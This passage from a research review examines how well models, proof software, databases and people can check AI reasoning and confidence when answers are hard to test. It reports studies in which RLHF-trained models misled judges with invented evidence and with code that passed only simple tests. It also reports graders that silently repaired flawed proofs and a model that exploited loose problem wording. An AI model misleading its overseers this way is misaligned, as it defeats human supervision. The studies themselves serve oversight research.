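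Other methods carry confidence from one step to the next. Mao and Venkat's running average, described earlier, was well calibrated on two small models. Gani and colleagues used it in one of their three estimates. In their data, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had an average score of 0.89 on competition mathematics and got 87% of the problems right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, its score was still 0.82, but it got only 11% right. Gani and colleagues averaged the score over all steps, whereas Mao and Venkat used its final value, so this is not an exact test of the method. It still suggests that good calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to harder ones.

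There is also no reliable correction for combining step confidences in agents that use tools over many turns. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that multiplying step confidences overestimates reliability on short question-answering tasks, because each step is overconfident. On long simulated household tasks, steps also depend substantially on one another. Steps that tend to succeed together make the product too low, which can partly cancel the effect of overconfidence. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), none of the tested ways of carrying uncertainty forward beat the best simple score for each combination of model and task, although the researchers chose that best score in hindsight.

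In long tasks, the most useful signal may come only at the end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters answer hard questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the final step, but no signal they tested was above 0.60 halfway through or reached 0.70 even at 90% of the way. Averaging over time or combining several signals hardly helped.

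They attribute the difference to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a test of persistent web search, 87% of attempts included at least one abandoned line of search. In one example, a model had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then jumped to 85% when it opened the Wikipedia page of Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer. The earlier figures were for searches it later dropped.

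The two studies measured different things, so this result need not conflict with Theron's. Li and colleagues compared confidence across questions of very different difficulty, which makes any signal perform better, and their models were larger and could look for evidence. Theron compared steps on problems that the model could sometimes solve, without any outside source. Li and colleagues also found that starting again when the final confidence was low worked better than intervening partway through, which agrees with Theron's counts favouring a fresh attempt over a repair. But when a claim can't be looked up, the model may never find a page like the one on Bartels to justify its rise in confidence at the end.

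## Experiments: checking by other models, sources and proof software

Models rarely notice an error in reasoning they are still writing, but they often notice it when shown the step by itself. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a very simple formal language that a program can check. The models often made a faulty inference in a proof and then rejected the same inference in isolation. A checker that sees the argument fresh may therefore be useful even if it knows no more than the model that wrote it.

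### Models that grade proofs

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked six models to mark written proofs as correct or incorrect without seeing reference solutions. Two were leading commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four were smaller open-weight ones. The proofs were for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Other models had written them, and human experts had graded them.

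The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a grader accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. A grader that rejects everything scores 50%. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also up to 25% less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row. Their main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often than the commercial models. The two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

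The grading instructions could matter more than the choice of model. Asking for strict step-by-step marking cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27%, because it made models reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a grader working line by line can miss how the overall structure of a proof justifies a step that looks doubtful by itself.

When GPT-OSS-120B accepted a flawed proof, it often either repeated the faulty inference and endorsed it, or supplied a missing argument itself and then marked the proof as complete. One prompt the researchers tried uses the second tendency by telling the model to repair the proof, and to mark the original as incorrect if it needed repairs.

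The researchers had another model search for prompts that would expose errors in 140 flawed proofs. A set of 12 prompts caught all but three of the errors, whereas the strictest single prompt caught 108. But some of these prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so a grader that required approval under all 12 would reject many correct proofs. The researchers therefore built a panel of 12 calls to the same model, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. With GPT-OSS-120B, the panel accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones on one of the three test sets. That set included the proofs used in the search, so these error rates may be slightly too low. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times worked less well because the votes were too similar.

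At these error rates, 86% of the accepted proofs are sound if half of all the proofs checked are sound, but only 61% are if one in five is.

### Checking a proof in pieces

A grader that reads a whole proof at once has to keep track of many assumptions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a method that avoids this by having a model rewrite the proof as modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are true. A final model call compares the reported errors with the original proof and discards those that are trivial or that only the rewriting caused. Like debate, the method breaks an argument into parts, but it checks all of them instead of relying on an opponent to pick the right one to check.

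One solution to an olympiad problem proves that a certain set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. The error is easy to see once the premise and conclusion appear together in one module. The misstated theorem in the equilibrium proof was a similar error.

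Rewriting is risky because the model may fix a flaw without flagging it, as GPT-OSS-120B did while grading. The researchers' prompts therefore forbid adding any justification, and a further check compares the rewrite with the original.

The hardest test used the 16 refereed proofs from First Proof, in which the referees had identified 24 separate errors. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, one pass of the new method found 66% of the errors (about 16), and 77% of its objections matched one of the referees', leaving about five unmatched. When the same model refereed each proof as a whole, it found 54% of the errors (about 13), and 76% of its objections matched, leaving about four unmatched. Further passes raised the new method's share of errors found to 71% but hardly helped plain refereeing. The model usually kept missing errors that it missed on its first reading.

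The test is small, and only three of the 16 proofs were correct, so it provides little evidence about how often the method would reject a sound proof. An unmatched objection may also point to a real error that the referees overlooked. GPT-5.5 decided which objections matched, so its blind spots could affect the scores. Even so, the method missed about a third of the errors in proofs where the referees had agreed on the serious faults.

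The researchers also collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the authors had later corrected. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, and eight passes, both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors and raised several objections per paper that matched none of them. Some of those objections may be right, because authors don't always mention every correction. The same model had found about 90% of the faulty steps on competition problems, so it did considerably worse on research papers, which are much closer to the work that supervisors need checked.

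### A second model's surprise

Reading a whole argument is a lot of work for a checker. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a much cheaper method for short answers. A second model reads the first model's answer, and the monitor records how probable it finds each token. If pₜ is the probability that the second model gives to token t of an answer with T tokens, its surprise is

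exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ).

If the checking model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the surprise is 2, and if it gives every token 0.01, the surprise is 100. In one example, Llama-3-8B confidently answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, when the correct year is 1941. Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability, so the surprise was high.

The researchers tested this with seven small open-weight models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, the second model's surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. A stronger checker was no more useful than a same-sized model from another family. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B, for instance, the AUROC was 0.90, while OLMo's own entropy did no better than chance. Although these two models are the same size, Qwen answered 72% of the questions correctly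 and OLMo 56%. Across all the pairs, however, the size of the gap in accuracy hardly mattered.

The accuracy gap between the checker and the model it checked did matter on TriviaQA, where models have to recall an answer instead of choosing from a list. Pairs with a large gap had an average AUROC of 0.78, and pairs with a small gap 0.59. A checker cannot easily recognise a wrong birthplace unless it knows the right one. No checker in the study was less accurate than the model it checked, so the results don't show whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one in this way.

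The method fails when both models make the same mistake, because a checker that has learned the same falsehood gives it a low surprise score. This probably happened when Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the AUROC fell to 0.42, so wrong answers tended to get slightly lower surprise scores than right ones. Mistral's own entropy reached an AUROC of 0.85. Replacing that signal with the checker's would have lost most of the available information.

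A checker can also work out its own answer, which the monitor then compares with the model's. This takes more computing, but on school mathematics it reached an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.62 for surprise. Asking the checker only whether the answer was right was barely better than chance on the other question sets, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.53.

### Errors that checkers share

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. They had proposed making critical systems safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program, running them all and taking the majority result. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor missile.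 They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But the programs' failures often coincided, and on two tests eight programs failed together. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already tested.

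*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It varied the agent system, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong option.

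| What the researchers measured | Observed | Expected without shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson: tests, out of a million, that two or more of 27 programs failed | 1,255 | about 126 |
| Ron and colleagues: the same, for 48 programs by AI agents | 429 | 115 |
| Kim and colleagues: matching wrong answers, 71 models, four options per question | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues: matching wrong answers, 349 models, mostly ten options | 42% | 13% |

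(The figure of 126 follows from the failure rates that Knight and Leveson list.)

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Models may therefore become less useful as checks on one another as they improve. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of the shared errors, because the best models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. But such mistakes are unlikely to account for most of an agreement rate of 60%.

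The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The grading model overrated weaker models because it marked the errors they shared with it as correct, and it underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. A weaker checker would therefore raise false alarms on exactly the questions that the stronger model answers correctly and the checker does not.

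A majority vote doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but identifying it would have required an answer key.

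Voting worked better for Ron and colleagues, who took the majority result from every possible group of three programs on each test. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two thirds of the groups never failed. The two findings differ partly because Ron and colleagues compared voting with the average program, whereas the legal study compared it with the best model, which a supervisor without an answer key could not identify. The kind of error also matters, because voting does not remove widely shared errors.

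### Checks against databases

A database of known facts doesn't share a model's blind spots in the same way. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a program that finds checkable claims in a model's answer, such as a compound's molecular formula, and looks them up in public databases. When a claim fails the check, the program gives the model the correct value and asks it to answer again. Across four models, this reduced the share of wrong formulas from 22% to 4%. Asking the models to criticise their own answers without outside information improved nothing, and it raised the error rate from 31% to 38% on formation energies, which measure how stable a compound is relative to its elements.

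The share of checked claims that pass can also serve as a confidence score for the answer. Its calibration error was 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the models' stated confidence. Adjusting the score with separate data reduced the error to 0.060. These figures don't measure how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

The models repaired 80% to 97% of the errors that the program flagged, so the final error rate depended mainly on how many errors the program caught. It caught 82% of the wrong formulas, and the models fixed 97% of those. With an initial error rate of 22%, that should leave 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or about 4.5%, close to the 4% observed. The program caught only 19% of the wrong formation energies, so their error rate fell only from 31% to 24%.

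A check of this kind can miss errors because it can't read the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, but it wrote them with subscript characters that the program couldn't interpret, so the check caught almost none of the errors. The check can also compare a claim with the wrong standard. For band gaps, which determine how well a material conducts electricity, the database contained calculated values, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts below measured ones, while the models had mostly given measured values. A simple comparison flagged 116 errors, of which 107 were false alarms.

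Accurate checks may cover the wrong part of an answer. Polat and colleagues wrote 52 tasks in which the final answer depended on a checkable fact, such as a molar mass calculated from a formula. Correcting the facts did not improve the final answers. Of these, 83% were right without the program and 80% with it, a difference that could be chance. In an audit of 205 flags, 203 concerned claims that did not affect the answer. When the researchers extended the program to calculate the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%.

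Databases are most useful for checking facts that models recall poorly. The models made no errors on the formulas of well-known compounds but got 58% wrong for the most recently catalogued ones, all of which have a database entry. Databases have no entries for compounds that nobody has made yet or for the answers to open questions.

### What proof software leaves open

Proof software can check new results because it doesn't need a known answer to compare them with. Once a person or a model has written a theorem and its proof in Lean, Lean's small core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results it has already accepted. The check doesn't depend on the author's confidence, and it is almost as reliable for long proofs as for short ones because the kernel leaves almost no doubt about any step.

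The kernel checks only the theorem as the author has written it in Lean. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number above 3 and below 2 is prime, because there are no such numbers to contradict it. Someone therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, though that is usually far less to check than the proof.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in unusual detail in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They formalised results on 13 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved most of these conjectures. The 13 Lean files have about 13,000 lines. None uses Lean's placeholder for unproved steps or adds axioms beyond the standard ones.

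To check the statements, the researchers had one model translate each Lean theorem back into English, with instructions to reproduce any mistake instead of fixing it. A second model then compared the translation with the original problem. An early draft of one theorem omitted the change of scale between two sets of coordinates, which would have made one of its conditions vacuous. Another omitted the requirement that a certain generalised surface not have whole-number multiplicities. The researchers corrected both, and the second model judged all 13 final versions faithful. Lean alone could not have revealed either omission, but the audit also relies on models, which may share errors.

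Some of the proofs also rely on facts that Lean did not check. Lean's mathematical library does not yet cover much of geometric analysis, so the researchers wrote the missing facts into the theorems as assumptions. The paper's summary mentions this for "a couple of questions", but its appendix describes such assumptions for eight of the nine problems it counts as solved. Many of the assumptions are established results, so this is a far smaller worry than an unchecked proof, but somebody still has to confirm that each one is true and that the Lean version expresses it correctly.

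Counterexamples avoid most of this trouble. One conjecture held that a certain weighted surface area is below 2 for every convex body in any dimension. The counterexample is a nine-dimensional cube with side length 4.8, whose weighted surface area is 18 × e^(−1.44) × erf(1.2)⁸, or about 2.01 (erf is a standard function related to the bell curve). Anyone with a calculator can confirm the number, and Lean verified the whole argument without extra assumptions.

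Two of the 13 results answered the wrong question. The researchers' version of one conjecture allowed a parameter a in an equation to be zero. When a is zero, the equation places no restriction on the solution, and the model used this to produce a counterexample. The version of the other conjecture left out a technical condition that its original authors had intended, and the model's counterexample violated that condition. In both cases the Lean theorem matched the English wording and the proof was valid, but the wording was wrong, so the researchers excluded both results from their count of solved problems. Neither checking the proof in Lean nor comparing the Lean theorem with the English wording can detect this kind of fault, because detecting it requires knowing what the people who posed the problem intended.

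### Steps that no check reaches

Suppose a model writes a report concluding that an AI system will answer honestly in use because it did so in 2,000 tests. Lean can check the statistical reasoning, a program can compare the reported number of failures with the test records, and a second model can look for gaps in the report. None of these checks settles whether the tests resemble real use closely enough. There is no source to look this up in, nobody has stated the question precisely enough for Lean to check, and the second model may have learned the same assumptions about testing as the first.

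The same is true of deciding which risks to test for, or what counts as an honest answer. The argument could have 17 steps that software or a database can check, each right 95% of the time, and three such judgements, each right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, chain confidence is 0.14 without any checking, and perfect checks on the 17 steps raise it only to 0.34.

The checks might make the argument look better than it is. The score Polat and colleagues used counts only the claims the program can check, so the report would get a perfect score once all 17 steps had passed.

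## Experiments with the people who supervise

When no check can settle a claim, a person has to judge it, often from little more than the model's own text. Researchers have tested how well people judge such text, but mostly with questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

### When an answer is available

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people who are unsure still decline to answer when an AI model offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy. Everyone could write "I don't know" or leave a blank, and some could also ask a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that this model almost always got wrong.

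In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with it declined 6% of the time. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved responses. This time, people declined 44% of the time without the model and 3% with it. In three further studies, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

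| Study | Declined, without AI / with AI | Right, without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, advice on request, no stakes | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| Study 2, 10-cent stakes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| Study 3, advice on request, no stakes | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| Study 3, stakes repeated before every question | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| Study 4, advice always shown, no stakes | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
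| Study 4, 10-cent stakes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Across the groups without stakes, access to the model cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without stakes, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 for people working alone and 76 for people with the model.

The stakes helped a little. In Study 2 people asked for advice 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4, and in all three studies people with the model got more answers right. In Studies 3 and 4 they also declined somewhat more often, but still far less than people who had no model. Based on the Study 4 figures, participants would have lost about 39 cents each over the six questions with the model and about 4 cents without it.

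These experiments do not show that AI models make people less accurate in general, because the researchers picked questions that the model would get wrong. Three newer commercial models often got the other questions right, though all three failed on Monica's car. An assistant that was right half the time would probably have raised people's scores. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was bad, sensible reliance on a good tool can't explain why people declined to answer less often. But participants presumably didn't know the advice was bad, and someone who expects an assistant to be right has a reason to answer. It remains untested whether people decline as rarely when the advice is usually correct.

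Like these participants, a supervisor of hard-to-test work sees a fluent answer but has no way to tell whether the model handles that kind of question badly.

### No visible sign of error

People might do better if wrong answers looked different from right ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) examined the language model, with about three billion parameters, that Apple lets app developers run on its devices. Its stated confidence in factual answers averaged 99% and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.47).

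The researchers collected 3,019 short answers that the model had given with at least 80% confidence, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong. They measured fifteen features that a user can see, including length, readability, hedges, specific details and the stated confidence. Right and wrong answers differed negligibly on every feature. A classifier that used all fifteen had an AUROC of 0.55, and a more flexible one had 0.57. The researchers took 0.60 as the lowest AUROC that could be of any practical use, and an equivalence test put both classifiers below it.

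The paper calls this result indistinguishable from chance. This is a slight overstatement, because the plausible range for the first classifier (0.525 to 0.571) is entirely above 0.5. The paper also describes the Apple model's errors as harder to detect than those of three similar models, but one of those models, Gemma, scored 0.54. The problem seems common to small models rather than particular to Apple's.

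No people took part in the audit. A reader who knows the subject can still recognise a wrong answer from its content, which the fifteen features leave out. Short answers also have less room for clues than a ten-page proof. But the classifier learned from thousands of labelled answers, and an ordinary user has no such training.

Pandey and colleagues also tried asking the model each question five times and withholding the answer when the responses disagreed. On factual questions, confident wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to 5%. But the model answered only 28% of the questions, so right answers fell from about 43 per 100 questions to 23. That 45% loss is within the range that Yona and colleagues would predict for a signal of ordinary quality.

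### Whether "I'm unsure" helps

A model could instead mark its doubtful answers and let the reader decide whether to trust them. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones. The hedges therefore carried some information, but a reader who believed every unhedged answer would still often have been misled.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how hedges affect people's decisions. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who could see the target pattern told an AI model which pieces to place. The person couldn't see the model's board, and the model often replied with a vague message that only repeated the instruction. In the new experiment, 210 people took the instructor's role and decided whether to accept each move. 36% of the moves were correct. The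 last column below combines that share with the acceptance rates.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Good decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| The same, with hedges that the researchers put only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
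| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

When people saw only the original message, they accepted right and wrong moves equally often. An exact description helped even without a hedge, because people could compare it with the instruction. Perfectly placed hedges helped further, although they covered only about half of the wrong moves.

Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did no better than the description alone. When a right move carried such a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. That rise is small enough to be chance, but it would also fit with readers taking the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

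The model's uncertainty separated right moves from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). The experiment therefore shows that uninformative hedges don't help, but not whether hedges based on a better signal would, such as the signals with AUROCs above 0.9 that some models reach on mathematics. The results with perfectly placed hedges suggest that people would use better hedges well, but those hedges would still miss confident errors. When the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, while the models' uncertainty barely changed because they had become confident in a lookalike. The experiment was also limited because participants judged recordings, so their decisions did not affect the game.

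### Long explanations

Explanations give readers more to examine, but they can also persuade. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 people one chain of reasoning about an image and a moral question, and asked whether it contained an error. The researchers had planted errors in most of the chains.

| Chain of reasoning | Share of readers who reported an error |
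|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69% |
| Invented detail | 66% |
| Missing step | 39% |
| No error | 15.5% |

People can catch errors when the text contains something wrong, but they are much worse at noticing missing steps. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common error in unaltered reasoning. If one chain in ten had a missing step and the rest were sound, only about 22% of readers' reports of errors would be correct.

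Confident wording, with phrases such as "without doubt", lowered the odds of reporting an error by almost 40% compared with neutral wording. A reader who would have reported half the errors would report about 38%. People who read the confident versions didn't report more trust in the system, so asking about trust would not have revealed the effect. Their trust mostly followed whether they agreed with the verdict (correlation 0.82). Supervisors who already expect a system to be safe therefore have a reason to decide what would count as an error before reading the conclusion.

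There is no agreed way to prove an answer to a moral question, so *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the science but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person saw eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The middle column below is calculated from the rates the paper reports.

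| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People made just as many correct judgements with the full reasoning as with the arguments for and against, so the figures don't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The full reasoning made people accept many more right answers and about as many wrong ones as before. Only the two-sided arguments clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, so a supervisor who fears a missed error more than a false alarm should prefer them. However, each group had only 25 people, so differences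 of six points could easily be chance. Even the best groups were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A better display may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people who checked the records of AI agents. They missed small but important errors in long lists of steps. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

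### Training on human approval

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves behind the errors reviewers miss. A 2024 experiment had seemed to support this directly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that a stand-in for human judges rates highly.

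Paid judges then reviewed the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training the models raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed correctness. On one version of the story task, the judges approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Some of the trained models invented supporting evidence, and others wrote programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

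A later attempt to reproduce the story result failed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length, so the remaining text didn't contain the answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). The program that gave the rewards was not given the story. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges.

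*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, reports Wen and colleagues' reply that they withheld the story from the reward program on purpose, because real judges have no time to read long documents. The original set-up was misleading as a description of ordinary training, but it does resemble hard-to-test work, where the judge lacks the evidence and the model may be guessing too. Even as evidence about such work, the result is fragile. When the critics cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the pattern of rising rewards and falling accuracy did not return. This test had no human judges, so nobody knows whether the newer model's arguments had become more convincing.

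### Something to check

In the puzzle experiment, showing people the board helped most, cutting their acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 30%. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites similar results from earlier experiments on factual claims, in which explanations made people rely on a model more, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers.

In Warren's *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and could open the underlying evidence. They used the evidence whether the system was right or wrong and however certain it was. They opened it less often when the system also gave a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed weak. An explanation can therefore make people less likely to check the evidence that would reveal its errors, especially if the explanation seems good.

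Another approach is to hide the model's answer from the people supervising it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 questions where confidence was low and human judgement was most needed. Some people saw the model's two leading answers. Others worked through smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers to the whole. When the model was right, people who saw its answers were right 25 percentage points more often than those who didn't. When it was wrong, seeing its answers gave no significant gain over working without help, and people adopted the wrong answer more than half the time. The group that worked in parts seemed less likely to copy the model's mistakes, but its accuracy on those questions was not significantly different.

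## Trials on research mathematics

When a new proof appears in research mathematics, people at first have almost nothing to check it against, but experts or proof software can often settle within weeks whether it works. Researchers can therefore record an AI system's claims while they are hard to test and later count how many were right. These trials come closer than any other kind to the situation of a supervisor who must rely on untested reasoning. They are small, though, because every verdict takes an expert's time or a formal proof.

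### A hundred forecasts

Khaitan and colleagues wrote their 13 Lean files for a larger test of whether a model knows what it can solve. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, by proof or counterexample, in one or two focused sessions. Half were little known and half moderately known. The model gave each a probability between 50% and 99% and worked on all of them until 1 September, using web search, numerical calculation and parallel copies of itself.

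Thirteen entries were unusable. Eight were already solved when the model made its forecasts. The model had solved two of these itself while compiling the list, and the other six had solutions in the literature, though it had listed five of them as open. Three more entries had no clear true-or-false statement. The last two were the misworded problems, where the model exploited the wording to produce counterexamples to unintended statements.

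On the remaining 87 problems, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It found nine, or 10.3%.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% for every problem. Always forecasting the overall success rate, 10.3%, would have scored about 0.09.

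The forecasts were more accurate as a ranking than as probabilities. Their AUROC was 0.714, so they could help someone choose which problems to try first. The 17 problems with a forecast of 75% or more included four of the nine successes, about twice as many as 17 problems picked at random would have included. Someone with time for only those 17 would have missed the other five solutions.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. If the forecasts had carried no information, four or more of the nine successes would still have landed among those 17 problems about 7% of the time. One argument also solved two linked problems and another solved three, so the nine solutions represent only six separate groups. When the researchers allowed for such links, using a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the plausible range for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance. The paper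 also does not establish that the model worked equally hard on every problem. If it tried harder on problems it thought it was more likely to solve, the extra effort would have helped its forecasts come true. According to the appendix, the comparison therefore does not prove a saving in computing, although the main text says that trying the top-ranked problems first would have been more efficient.

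The way the model chose the problems probably explains part of the overconfidence. If a forecaster's estimates are right on average but noisy, and it keeps only the 100 most promising conjectures from a much longer list, it will keep too many that it happened to overrate. This effect would have to be very strong to turn 10% into 62% by itself. The same filter may also have made the ranking look worse than it is, because problems that the model could confidently dismiss never reached the final list.

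Khaitan and colleagues studied one model in one field, and chose the model based on their own experience. They also acknowledge that ruling out rediscovery would take more thorough literature searches. But the overconfidence is too large for these limitations to explain. Counting all 100 entries as the model first listed them, including the 13 unusable ones, raises the success rate only to 13%.

### A reduction mistaken for a proof

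The researchers traced many of the failed high forecasts to mistaking a clean reduction for most of a proof. A reduction replaces a problem with another whose solution would settle the first. Much good mathematics proceeds this way, but the remaining problem may contain all the difficulty.

The model's highest forecast among the valid problems, 90%, concerned the index of a certain minimal hypersurface. Minimal surfaces are mathematical analogues of soap films, and the index counts the independent ways to deform one so that its area shrinks. The model reduced the question to a family of inequalities but never proved them. It gave 85% to a claim that another such surface has index four, and reduced this to the signs of two explicit quantities. Lean verified the reduction, but the signs are still unproved, so the conjecture remains open. In other cases, numerical tests gave the sign the model's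 argument needed, but the margin shrank to zero as some parameter approached its limit, and the tests were inconclusive there.

Chain confidence can be no higher than the chance of proving the one remaining inequality, however many routine steps are already finished.

In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe the same failure in proofs written by AI systems. They call it failing by omission, because the text reads as finished although a required part is still open. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' experiment, in which human readers noticed missing steps far less often than contradictions.

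### Before the attempt and after it

Khaitan and colleagues recorded both the model's forecasts and its judgements about finished answers. The model forecast about 54 solutions but put forward only 11 answers to the 92 problems that were open at the time. All 11 were correct for the wording as given, and nine answered the question the conjecture's proposers had intended. For 75 of the other problems, the record lists partial progress but no claimed solution.

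The same system that was far too optimistic before it started was accurate about what it had finished. This is weak evidence about the model's self-knowledge, because much of the accuracy came from the procedure. Each record had to name the smallest remaining obstruction, so the model could not report progress without also reporting what was missing. A separate copy of the model then checked the assumptions, calculations and scope of every claimed solution before the researchers accepted it. The paper does not report how many claims this copy rejected. If it rejected many, the model that wrote them was still guessing and the check caught the guesses.

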